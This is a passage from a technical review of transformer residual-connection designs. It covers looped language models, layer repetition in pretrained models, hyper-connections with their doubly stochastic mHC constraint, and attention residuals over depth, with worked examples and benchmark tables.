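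LayerNorm Scaling limits the growth of the residual stream by multiplying the normalised input of layer ℓ by 1/√ℓ. If each layer's addition to the stream shrinks in the same proportion, the squared lengths of the additions are 1, ½, ⅓ and so on, which sum to about 5.2 after 100 layers instead of 100. But the hundredth addition is also ten times shorter, which makes it about 4% as long as the stream, compared with 10% without the scaling. In this idealised case, the scaling weakens late layers further unless training enlarges their weights.

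Later tests are consistent with that worry. *Do Depth-Grown Models Overcome the Curse of Depth?* (2025) found that LayerNorm Scaling did not noticeably improve the use of depth and concentrated computation in earlier layers. Adding layers gradually during training did make models rely more on their late layers, in the same paper's tests of models with 360 million and 1.7 billion parameters. *LayerRoPE* (2026) found that models with LayerNorm Scaling got worse beyond 96 layers, while ordinary pre-norm models kept improving up to 256 layers and got worse at 512.

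### Models that repeat the same layers

Looped language models put the strong refinement claim into practice by running the same layers repeatedly. In *Scaling up Test-Time Compute with Latent Reasoning*, Geiping, McLeish and colleagues (2025) trained one called Huginn, with 3.5 billion parameters, on 800 billion tokens. Two layers turn the text into vectors e. A core R of four layers then updates a state s, which starts out random:

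sᵢ = R(e, sᵢ₋₁).

Two more layers turn the last state into a prediction. The number of repetitions varied randomly during training and averaged about 32. With 32 repetitions, the eight layers form a network 132 layers deep.

The first two large training runs failed. In one, each repetition made the token vectors more alike until they were all the same, much like the rank collapse that Dong and colleagues had described. In the other, the core learned to ignore the incoming state, so the model predicted no better with 32 repetitions than with one. The third run succeeded with more normalisation and a much lower learning rate.

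Its accuracy on ARC, a set of grade-school science questions in an easy and a hard part, rose with the number of repetitions:

| Repetitions | Easy part | Hard part |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 34.9% | 24.1% |
| 4 | 57.2% | 23.0% |
| 8 | 66.1% | 32.5% |
| 16 | 68.4% | 34.4% |
| 32 | 69.9% | 38.2% |

The looped model trained by Geiping and colleagues solved 42% of GSM8K problems when it repeated its core 32 times and none when it ran the core once. They also trained a second model with the same number of parameters that ran the core only once. After 180 billion training tokens, this model solved 2.2% of the problems and the looped model solved 10.2%. The looped model did many times more computation per token, so the comparison shows that repetition helps, but not that repeating layers works as well as using separate ones.

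Later looped models were trained at a larger scale. The Ouro models, introduced in *Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2025), have 1.4 and 2.6 billion parameters, were trained on 7.7 trillion tokens, and perform comparably to ordinary models several times their size. Ouro's developers cut the number of loops from eight to four after the loss began to spike. *Closing the Loop* (2026) points out that the headline results for Ouro and Huginn compare them with models trained on other data, so the contribution of looping is unclear. In that paper's own experiment, Qwen3-1.7B with loops and further training did better than the same model with only the further training, but worse than a larger ordinary model.

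Sukthanker and Cameron (2026) review the matched comparisons in *There Is No Free Loop*. Looped models trained from scratch predict text less well than ordinary models that use the same amount of computation, though they reason well. One estimate puts the benefit of repeating a block at about half that of adding a separate one. These results resemble those of Jastrzębski and colleagues for ResNets with shared blocks. The strong claim is therefore partly right, since repeating a block achieves part of what a new block would. Each loop also adds to the time per token when the model runs, and *LoopCoder-v2* (2026) notes that standard implementations store a separate set of attention keys and values for every loop, which uses more memory.

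### Whether the state settles

If repetition refines an estimate, each repetition should change the state less until it settles. Blayney, Arroyo and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Analysis of Looped Reasoning Language Models*, ran four looped models for 128 repetitions. The states of Huginn, a converted Llama and a model called Parcae settled quickly, but Ouro's kept drifting.

Layers can keep adding to the stream after a loop has settled. Suppose a loop has two layers and the input is 4. The first layer halves the state and adds the input, and the second subtracts 3. Starting from 0, the state goes to 4 and then 1 in the first loop, to 4.5 and 1.5 in the second, and to 4.75 and 1.75 in the third. It approaches a cycle between 5 and 2, in which the first layer adds 3 and the second removes it. Blayney and colleagues found such cycles in the three models that settled. The state after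 each layer approached its own fixed value, and the loop moved through these values in turn.

The example also shows why most of these models feed in the input at every loop. If the first layer added a constant instead, the state would end in the same place whatever the question was. *Per-Token Fixed-Point Convergence in Depth-Recurrent Transformers* (2026) adds that the state can drift away from the input over many loops if the input is not repeated. Ouro does not repeat its input. Blayney and colleagues found that, in untrained networks, every design was unstable without the repeated input, and Ouro's normalisation was unstable even with it.

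In the example, the distance from the resting state halves with each loop. *Solve the Loop* (2026) proves that the error shrinks by at least a fixed factor per loop if the core brings nearby states closer together, but notes that a trained transformer may not have this property. Blayney and colleagues measured the corresponding factor for the linear part of the loop in three converted models and got 0.45 to 0.52.

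Not every token settles in the same way. Geiping and colleagues saw some states circle and others drift steadily in one direction, for instance on numbers in mathematics problems. *Towards Looped Models Done Right, Part II* (2026) reports that tokens in Huginn settle at different depths, and that this depth correlates only weakly with their position in the text (rank correlation 0.14).

Huginn also benefits from more loops when its prompt contains more worked examples. On the hard part of ARC, its accuracy stopped improving after 8 to 12 loops with no examples, and after about 32 loops with 25 to 50 examples. But the number of loops is a poor measure of difficulty, since predictions settled about 3.5 loops sooner on high-school mathematics than on moral scenarios.

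The layers within each loop still perform different operations. In the converted Llama, the opening and closing layers kept the first and last stages of the original model, and the core cycled repeatedly through the middle stages. The model therefore repeats a short sequence of different operations, which is a looser form of the strong claim than every layer doing the same thing.

### Repeating layers of an ordinary model

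A harder test is to repeat layers in a model that was not trained with loops. In *Inner Loop Inference for Pretrained Transformers*, Lys, Gripon and colleagues (2026) ran blocks of layers in Gemma 2 2B three times, trying every start and end. All the looped versions did worse than the original on WinoGrande, a test of which noun a pronoun refers to. When they instead averaged the state over the repetitions, the best block raised accuracy from 68.75% to 69.53%. That gain is within the margin of error, and they chose the block using the same test. Gains on other tests were similarly small, and results for Llama 3 8B were mixed. Random noise of the same size did not help, so the gains may reflect some useful refinement.

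Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Training-Free Looped Transformers*, explain the failure of plain repetition with the Euler step. Take the earlier equation dx/dt = x, starting from 1, where one step of size 1 gives 2. Running the block again gives 4, which approximates the solution at time 2. Lizhang Chen and colleagues instead take K smaller steps toward time 1:

xₖ₊₁ = xₖ + (g(xₖ) − xₖ)/K,

where g is the block of layers. Two half-steps give 1.5 and then 2.25, which is closer to the exact value of 2.718. Yet the later layers learned to work with 2, so a more accurate solution is not necessarily more useful to them. In a toy network, the error was 0.015 without looping, 0.36 with two half-steps and 2.88 with plain repetition. For language models, the method mixes the result with the block's original output, which keeps it nearer to what later layers expect.

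The largest gain they highlight was 2.64 percentage points, for Qwen3-4B-Instruct on a harder version of MMLU. The results depended heavily on how many layers were looped. In the 28-layer Qwen3-1.7B, taking half-steps through four middle layers raised the average over 16 tasks by 0.55 points, but doing so through six layers lowered it by 0.82 points, and through all 28 by 27.7 points. Repeating every layer should not have been so damaging if the whole network refined a single estimate.

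Plain repetition has also helped in some cases. The blog post *LLM Neuroanatomy II* reports a search over thousands of ways to repeat layers in Qwen3.5-27B, which has 64 layers. Running one layer near the middle twice raised the score on a test of emotional understanding by 0.09 on a scale from 0 to 1, and on an arithmetic test by 0.02. Repeating eight layers raised the scores only slightly more. The post compared 397 finalists and reported the gains on the same questions, which probably makes the gains look larger than they are.

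Researchers also disagree about which layers are best to repeat. Eyal, Dershowitz and Bar (2025), in *Layer Duplication in LLMs*, report that duplicating the attention sublayers of the first layers often helps, although most other researchers favour repeating the middle layers. Li, Li and Zhou (2025), in *Skip a Layer or Loop it?*, choose which layers to skip or repeat for each input.

These studies mostly compare a looped model with the model it came from. Sukthanker and Cameron set a stricter standard. They added loops to Qwen3.5 models during a short final round of training and compared each with a twin that had the same training but no loop. The loops made each token about 25% more expensive. On two mathematics tests, the average accuracies were:

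| Model | Without loop | With loop |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 billion parameters | 44.2% | 48.3% |
| 4 billion | 82.7% | 82.3% |
| 9 billion | 86.5% | 85.9% |

Only the difference for the smallest model was statistically significant. Part of that gain came from completing answers that would otherwise have run out of space. A simple rule that stops the reasoning in time raised the smallest model's score to 54% without a loop, which was higher than its score with the loop alone. When both versions used the rule and the same amount of computation, the looped version still scored higher, at 57.3% compared with 54.8%.

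Easy tests did not limit the larger models' scores. On harder problems, the 9-billion-parameter model scored 6 to 13 points higher than the 4-billion-parameter model, while the loop changed the smaller model's accuracy by less than one point. These models gained accuracy from separate layers and more parameters that they did not gain from another pass through the same layers.

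## Networks with several streams or attention over depth, 2024 to 2026

With or without loops, nearly all the language models discussed so far carry a single residual stream. Before normalisation, each sublayer reads the plain sum of the token's embedding v₀ and the outputs v₁ to vₘ of the m sublayers before it. Since 2024, several groups have built transformers that read a weighted sum instead:

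c₀v₀ + c₁v₁ + c₂v₂ + … + cₘvₘ.

The network learns the weights c, which can differ between sublayers and between tokens. Hyper-connections produce these weights by carrying several streams and mixing the streams at every sublayer. Attention residuals keep the earlier outputs separate and compute the weights directly.

### Hyper-connections

In *Hyper-Connections* (2024), Zhu, Huang and colleagues at ByteDance argued that the usual transformer designs each avoid one problem but cause another. In pre-norm transformers, the inputs to deep layers become so alike that further layers contribute little. Normalising after the addition avoids this by shrinking older contributions at every sublayer, but the gradient then shrinks too. The researchers attributed both problems to setting the connection's strength in advance, so they let the network learn it.

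A network with hyper-connections carries n streams, which all start as copies of the embedding. At each sublayer, stream i becomes

xᵢ′ = Aᵢ₁x₁ + … + Aᵢₙxₙ + qᵢ · F(p₁x₁ + … + pₙxₙ).

The read weights p set how much of each stream the sublayer takes in, the write weights q set how much of the sublayer's output each stream receives, and the matrix A mixes the streams. After the last sublayer, the network adds the streams. In the dynamic version, which worked best, part of each weight depends on the token. Each weight is one number applied to a whole vector, so using four streams adds only about 0.03% to the parameters of a 1.2-billion-parameter model.

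At the start of training, each sublayer reads from one stream, writes its output equally to all the streams and does not mix them. The streams are therefore identical, and the network computes the same function as an ordinary pre-norm transformer.

After 500 billion tokens of training, the 1.2-billion-parameter models compared as follows:

| Network | Validation loss | Average test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
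| Ordinary residual connections | 2.811 | 62.5% |
| Hyper-connections, 1 stream | 2.819 | 62.3% |
| 2 streams | 2.802 | 63.0% |
| 4 streams | 2.781 | 63.8% |
| 8 streams | 2.778 | 62.8% |

With only one stream, the network with learned weights did slightly worse than the ordinary network. If the only stream fades its old content, that content is lost to every later sublayer, but a second stream can preserve it.

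In a model with 7 billion parameters, using four streams lowered the loss from 2.581 to 2.559. Training loss spiked often in the ordinary model but never in the one with four streams. The largest gain came in a mixture-of-experts model, which runs only a few of its many MLPs for each token. Its accuracy on the hard part of the ARC benchmark rose from 41.8% to 47.8%.

The weight c of one sublayer's output in a later sublayer's input is the product of the earlier sublayer's write weights, every mixing matrix in between, and the later sublayer's read weights. Defa Zhu and colleagues computed these weights for the smaller model with four streams. Sublayers relied mostly on the few just before them and on the lowest layers. The embedding contributed to most sublayers' inputs but was absent from the final output. In an ordinary network, some component would have to cancel the embedding to remove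 it from the output. Layer 12 took very little from layer 11, so the two could almost have run in parallel. This agrees with the mild effect of swapping neighbouring layers in ordinary models.

The extra streams require little computation but a lot of memory traffic. *Frac-Connections* (Zhu, Huang and colleagues, 2025), by the same team, splits the existing stream into parts instead of copying it, which saves memory and keeps some of the benefit.

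### Why unconstrained mixing amplifies signals

A stream's contents after one sublayer are multiplied by all the mixing matrices between it and a much later sublayer. An ordinary residual connection has a 1 in place of this product, the term in the identity-mapping formula that lets the signal pass through unchanged. If the matrices amplify the streams even slightly, the amplification compounds with depth, as it does with scaled shortcuts in a ResNet.

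In *mHC*, Xie, Wei and colleagues at DeepSeek (2025) found this kind of growth when they trained a 27-billion-parameter model with four-stream hyper-connections. The largest row or column sum of the product of the matrices, which measures the worst-case amplification, peaked at about 3,000. The loss and the size of the gradient both jumped at around step 12,000.

Xie and colleagues' remedy, manifold-constrained hyper-connections (mHC), forces every mixing matrix to be doubly stochastic, meaning that it has no negative entries and each row and column sums to 1. The network first computes an unrestricted matrix and exponentiates its entries to make them positive. They then apply 20 rounds of Sinkhorn normalisation, each of which divides every column by its sum and then every row by its sum.

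Suppose there are two streams and exponentiation has given a matrix with rows (4, 1) and (1, 1):

| Step | First row | Second row |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 4, 1 | 1, 1 |
| Divide by column sums | 0.80, 0.50 | 0.20, 0.50 |
| Divide by row sums | 0.62, 0.38 | 0.29, 0.71 |
| After a second round | 0.66, 0.34 | 0.33, 0.67 |
| Limit | ⅔, ⅓ | ⅓, ⅔ |

If the streams hold 6 and 3, the limiting matrix turns them into 5 and 4, and the total stays at 9. The starting matrix would have produced 27 and 9, a total of 36. The limiting matrix preserves the total because each column divides one stream's content into shares that sum to 1. Each row also sums to 1, so every new value is a weighted average of the old ones and can't exceed the largest of them. The backward pass uses the same matrix with rows and columns swapped, so the same properties hold for the gradient. They also hold at any depth, because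 the product of doubly stochastic matrices is doubly stochastic.

Adding up the update equation over all streams makes the effect plain:

x₁′ + … + xₙ′ = x₁ + … + xₙ + (q₁ + … + qₙ) · F(p₁x₁ + … + pₙxₙ).

The sum of the streams follows an ordinary residual connection, with a multiplier on F. The constraint therefore restores the identity path for the sum, while the individual streams can still exchange content. Its drawback is that repeated mixing makes the streams alike unless the sublayers write differently to each or the matrices stay close to the identity. In the example, the gap between the streams falls from 3 to 1, and applying the matrix again would reduce it to ⅓.

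In the 27-billion-parameter model, the constraint cut the peak amplification from about 3,000 to 1.6. (It is not exactly 1 because 20 rounds only approximate the limit.) Training ran smoothly, and the final loss was 0.021 below that of the ordinary model. Five of the eight benchmark results were:

| Test | Ordinary | Unconstrained | mHC |
|---|---|---|---|
| BBH (hard reasoning tasks) | 43.8 | 48.9 | 51.0 |
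| DROP (reading and arithmetic) | 47.0 | 51.6 | 53.9 |
| GSM8K | 46.7 | 53.2 | 53.8 |
| MATH | 22.0 | 26.4 | 26.0 |
| MMLU | 59.0 | 63.0 | 63.4 |

mHC beat the ordinary model on all eight tests and the unconstrained version on seven. In models of 3, 9 and 27 billion parameters, its advantage in loss shrank only slightly with size.

These results support the optimisation reading, which predicts that any change to the link compounds with depth. They are stronger evidence about stability than about final quality, since the unconstrained model recovered from its jump in loss and scored almost as well. Defa Zhu and colleagues had seen no instability in their smaller models.

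With four streams, a direct implementation moves about 34 numbers to or from memory for each dimension of the stream at every sublayer, compared with 3 for an ordinary residual connection. After much engineering, DeepSeek reduced the added training time to 6.7%. *xHC* (2026) reduces the overhead of using more streams by letting every sublayer read all of them but update only a few. DeepSeek has since used mHC in its released V4 models, including V4-Pro. Qin, Zhang and colleagues cite V4-Pro in *Multi-Stream Attention Residuals* (2026) as evidence that the method works at the trillion-parameter scale.

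### Attention residuals

*Attention Residuals* (Kimi Team, 2026), from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, makes a different criticism of the running sum. The sum merges all earlier outputs, so a later sublayer can't take one without the others. It also grows with depth, which weakens the effect of late layers.

The Kimi Team removed the running sum. Each sublayer instead reads

α₀v₀ + α₁v₁ + … + αₘvₘ, where αᵢ = exp(w · norm(vᵢ)) / Σⱼ exp(w · norm(vⱼ)).

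The vector w is the sublayer's learned query, which is the same for every token. The function norm divides a vector by the root mean square of its entries, so that a source does not gain weight just because its vector has a large magnitude. The weights are a softmax over depth, and they vary from token to token because the outputs v do. All queries start at zero, so every source initially has the same weight.

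For example, let the embedding be (4, 0), the first sublayer's output (0, 2) and the query (0, 1). After normalisation the two sources are (1.41, 0) and (0, 1.41), so their scores are 0 and 1.41 and their weights 0.20 and 0.80. The next sublayer receives about (0.78, 1.61), which comes mostly from the shorter vector. An ordinary residual stream would have given it the sum, (4, 2).

Attention over depth takes more memory, because the network has to keep one vector per sublayer for every token, while an ordinary residual network keeps only the latest sum. Small training runs already store these vectors for backpropagation. Large runs usually discard and recompute them, and also split the layers across many machines, which would then have to send each other all the earlier vectors.

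The block version therefore adds outputs as usual within each block of consecutive sublayers, and attends only to the finished block sums, the embedding and the current block's partial sum. Using about eight blocks kept most of the gain. Memory traffic is 5.5 numbers per dimension at each sublayer. The block version added under 4% to training time, even with the layers spread over many machines, and under 2% to inference time.

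The Kimi Team compared four designs at five sizes, using training settings chosen for the ordinary model. The last column shows a simplified form of mHC.

| Active parameters | Ordinary | Block version | Full version | mHC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 194 million | 1.931 | 1.909 | 1.899 | 1.906 |
| 241 million | 1.895 | 1.875 | 1.874 | 1.869 |
| 296 million | 1.829 | 1.809 | 1.804 | 1.807 |
| 436 million | 1.766 | 1.746 | 1.737 | 1.747 |
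| 528 million | 1.719 | 1.693 | 1.692 | 1.694 |

The block version matched the loss of an ordinary model trained with 1.25 times as much computation. All the new designs clearly beat the ordinary model, but the differences among them were small. At 241 million parameters, mHC was the best.

In a 48-billion-parameter model trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, the block version matched or beat the ordinary design on all 15 benchmarks. The score on MMLU rose from 73.5% to 74.6%, and on a mathematics test from 53.5% to 57.1%. The largest gain was on GPQA-Diamond, from 36.9% to 44.4%, but that test has only 198 questions, so the gain amounts to about 15 more correct answers. Raschka, in *Attention Residuals*, calls the improvements consistent but modest.

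Moonshot then used the method in Kimi K3. According to *Kimi K3 Reveals How a Giant Frontier AI Model Works*, the company says that training was about 2.5 times as efficient as it was for the previous model, but this figure reflects the combined effect of several changes. Raschka's *Kimi K3 Architecture Notes* records that Moonshot released the weights in July 2026, so outside researchers can now examine attention residuals in a large model. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026) describes another model that uses the block version, with eight sublayers per block.

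### What selective reading adds

The Kimi Team tested variants of the design in a model with 436 million active parameters. The loss was 1.766 with ordinary residual connections, which sum all earlier outputs equally, and 1.737 with attention over all earlier outputs. When each sublayer could attend only to the embedding and the latest eight outputs, the loss was 1.764, so nearly all the improvement came from being able to select more distant outputs.

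This favours the shared-channel reading, in which a component may need something specific that another wrote many layers earlier. It is harder to explain if the running sum is a single estimate that each layer improves, because the latest estimate should then contain what the next layer needs. The learned weights also support the shared-channel reading, though less strongly. Each sublayer gave most weight to the output just before it, but some also gave weight to much earlier outputs, and the embedding kept a noticeable weight throughout. Attention sublayers drew on a wider range of earlier outputs than MLPs did.

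It is less clear how much the choice has to depend on the token. The paper stresses this dependence because DenseFormer, an earlier design with learned but fixed weights over depth, showed no gain (a loss of 1.767). But when the team replaced the queries in its own design with fixed weights, the model kept more than half of the improvement, with a loss of 1.749. Computing the query from the current token lowered the loss further, to 1.731, but required more computation.

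Attention residuals also qualify the lesson of mHC. The full version trains well without any link that copies its input with a weight of 1. The 48-billion-parameter model used the block version. Its outputs stayed bounded in size, and its gradients were more even across depth than those of the ordinary model. Attention residuals and mHC both limit the total weight on earlier content. That limit may be what deep training requires, with the identity path as the simplest way to provide it.

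### Depth or sequence

In *Residual Stream Duality in Modern Transformer Architectures*, Yifan Zhang (2026) argues that depth is usually the wrong place for this kind of mixing. Zhang first notes that one token's stream vectors, listed layer by layer, form a sequence. Attending to the last K entries of that sequence is the same calculation as sliding-window attention, in which a token attends to the K most recent tokens.

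The two are equivalent on paper but not on hardware. Existing software already stores recent tokens and processes them efficiently. Attention over depth needs a second store, indexed by layer, which machines holding different layers must pass along. Yifan Zhang therefore recommends adding short sliding-window attention along the text when the aim is flexible local mixing. To improve the residual connection itself, the paper recommends Deep Delta Learning, which Yifan Zhang helped to develop. In its simplest form, that method computes

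x′ = x + β(v − k · x)k,

where k is a direction of length 1. With β = 1, the update erases whatever the stream held along k and writes v there.

The paper reports no experiments, and the equivalence it describes covers the operation but not the information available to it. Attending to neighbouring tokens can't recover an early layer's output for the current token. Yifan Zhang accepts this and makes an exception for designs whose purpose is to retrieve earlier layers' outputs. The block version's small overhead also weakens the practical objection.

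*Multi-Head Attention Residuals* (2026) extends attention residuals by letting several heads attend over depth, giving each slice of the stream its own softmax. When the Kimi Team had tried this change earlier, it slightly raised the loss, from 1.746 to 1.752. *Low-Rank Attention Residuals* (2026) instead computes the attention weights in far fewer dimensions than the stream has.

Qin and colleagues instead keep each vector whole and make three further versions of it, which blend in the preceding tokens over windows of 4, 8 and 12. Each version has its own softmax over depth, and the sublayer reads a weighted combination of the results. This is the strongest of these variants up to autumn 2026:

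| | Ordinary | mHC | Attention residuals | Multi-stream version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of 12 tests, 18 billion parameters | 37.5 | 41.7 | 41.8 | 45.7 |
| Average of 12 tests, 28 billion parameters | 44.6 | 47.4 | 49.4 | 52.4 |
| Computation saved at equal loss | 1× | 1.30× | 1.35× | 1.58× |

In a 10-billion-parameter model, attention residuals reached a loss of 1.867 and the new design reached 1.847. Without the blending of neighbouring tokens, the new design reached only 1.862, so three-quarters of its advantage came from mixing along the text, as Yifan Zhang had suggested. The main ablations don't test the same blending with an ordinary residual sum, so they can't show how much of the gain requires attention over depth. Combining mHC with attention residuals gave 1.861, hardly better than attention residuals alone, which suggests that the two provide largely the same benefit.

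### Whether streams specialise

In *Ablate and Rescue*, Peng, Rai and colleagues (2026) trained a 781-million-parameter mHC model to test whether its four streams carry different information or copies of the same content. At a chosen layer, they set two streams to zero and measured the KL divergence between the original and altered predictions. They then restored one of the two streams and calculated what fraction of that divergence this removed. They froze the mixing matrices at their original values, because the matrices would otherwise have changed in response to the missing streams.

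Streams 0 and 2 could largely substitute for each other. Restoring stream 0 alone undid 81% of the damage, and restoring stream 2 alone undid 75%. The contents of streams 1 and 3 looked similar by a standard measure, but restoring stream 1 alone undid 67% of the damage, compared with 82% for stream 3.

A high recovery is easier to get than it seems. For small changes, KL divergence grows with the square of the change, so the recoveries of two unrelated streams would add up to about 100%. The recoveries of streams 0 and 2 add up to 155%, and those of the other pairs add up to 138 to 149%. So all the streams overlap, and the redundancy that Peng and colleagues found in one pair is only somewhat stronger than in the rest. The comparison is rough because setting whole streams to zero is not a small change.

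Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *How Does mHC Use Its Residual Streams?*, report that Alimaskina and colleagues found a single dominant stream in unconstrained models of 120 and 360 million parameters, which carried most of the reading, writing and interpretable features. Initializing the streams differently reduced this dominance.

Zhao and colleagues studied DeepSeek-V4-Flash, which has 284 billion parameters, 43 layers and four streams. They measured how many streams a sublayer uses by converting its weights into shares and dividing 1 by the sum of the squared shares. Equal shares give 4, while shares of 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1 give 1.9. By this measure, sublayers read from an average of 2.0 streams and wrote to an average of 1.8.

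The main source changed with depth, from streams 0 and 1 at 32 of the 44 sublayers in the first half to streams 2 and 3 at 36 of the 42 in the second. After the first layer, the average cosine similarity between streams was 0.40, so they shared some content without being copies. Keeping only each token's three largest read or write weights raised perplexity by at most 2.7%, but keeping only two raised it by 12 to 14%.

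Streams may stay nearly identical unless training pushes them apart. Agarwal, Maitri and colleagues (2026), in *Objective-Specialized Residual Streams in Manifold-Constrained Hyper-Connections*, added four streams to a pretrained text encoder and fine-tuned it for two kinds of document search, by matching words and by matching meaning. The streams stayed nearly identical when both tasks read all of them. When each task read its own pair, the two pairs separated in the last layers, to a cosine of about 0.26, while streams within a pair remained almost the same (0.99). The average search score rose from 0.441 to 0.453. Because the streams began as exact copies and fine-tuning was short, the near-duplicates in the first case are weak evidence about models trained with several streams from the start.

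### How much the mixing matters

In DeepSeek's own ablation, the mixing matrix accounted for 0.022 of the 0.027 reduction in loss from hyper-connections. It mattered less in later tests. Agarwal and colleagues retrained their models without mixing, and search quality did not fall. In DeepSeek-V4-Flash, removing the mixing from layers 22 to 42 raised perplexity by only 1.9%, though removing it from the first 22 layers raised perplexity by 41%. Replacing each early matrix with its average over many tokens raised perplexity by only 0.2%, so the model needs the early mixing but hardly needs to adapt it to the text.

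These findings are compatible. DeepSeek ran its ablation on unconstrained hyper-connections, where the matrix can strengthen or weaken a stream as well as exchange content between streams. Part of the 0.022 may have come from weakening streams, and mHC does not allow the total across streams to weaken. Removing a part from a trained model shows only that the rest of the model had come to rely on it, and a model trained without early mixing might not have needed it. Qin and colleagues describe a design for the Qwen3.8-Next models that keeps several streams without a mixing matrix.

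### Tools that assume one stream

Peng and colleagues point out that most interpretability methods assume a single residual stream. In a model with mHC, the logit lens could decode the sum of the streams, which follows an ordinary residual equation. But each sublayer reads its own weighted mixture of the streams, not necessarily their sum, so the decoded prediction may not reflect what the next sublayer receives.

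Virtual weights, the products RO of a later component's input matrix R and an earlier component's output matrix O, need a similar correction. Each becomes c · RO, where c is the weight on that pair of sublayers. The contributions are still summed, but c usually depends on the token, so a researcher can't calculate the strength of a connection from the trained weights alone and has to record c while the model runs.

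Attention residuals make path patching easier because each sublayer's contribution to a later one already has its own weight. The result depends on whether the researcher removes a contribution before or after the softmax. Setting its weight to zero after the softmax leaves the other contributions unchanged. Removing the source before the softmax increases all the others, because the remaining weights still have to sum to 1. The final normalisation in ordinary models has a similar effect, partly offsetting the removal of a head.
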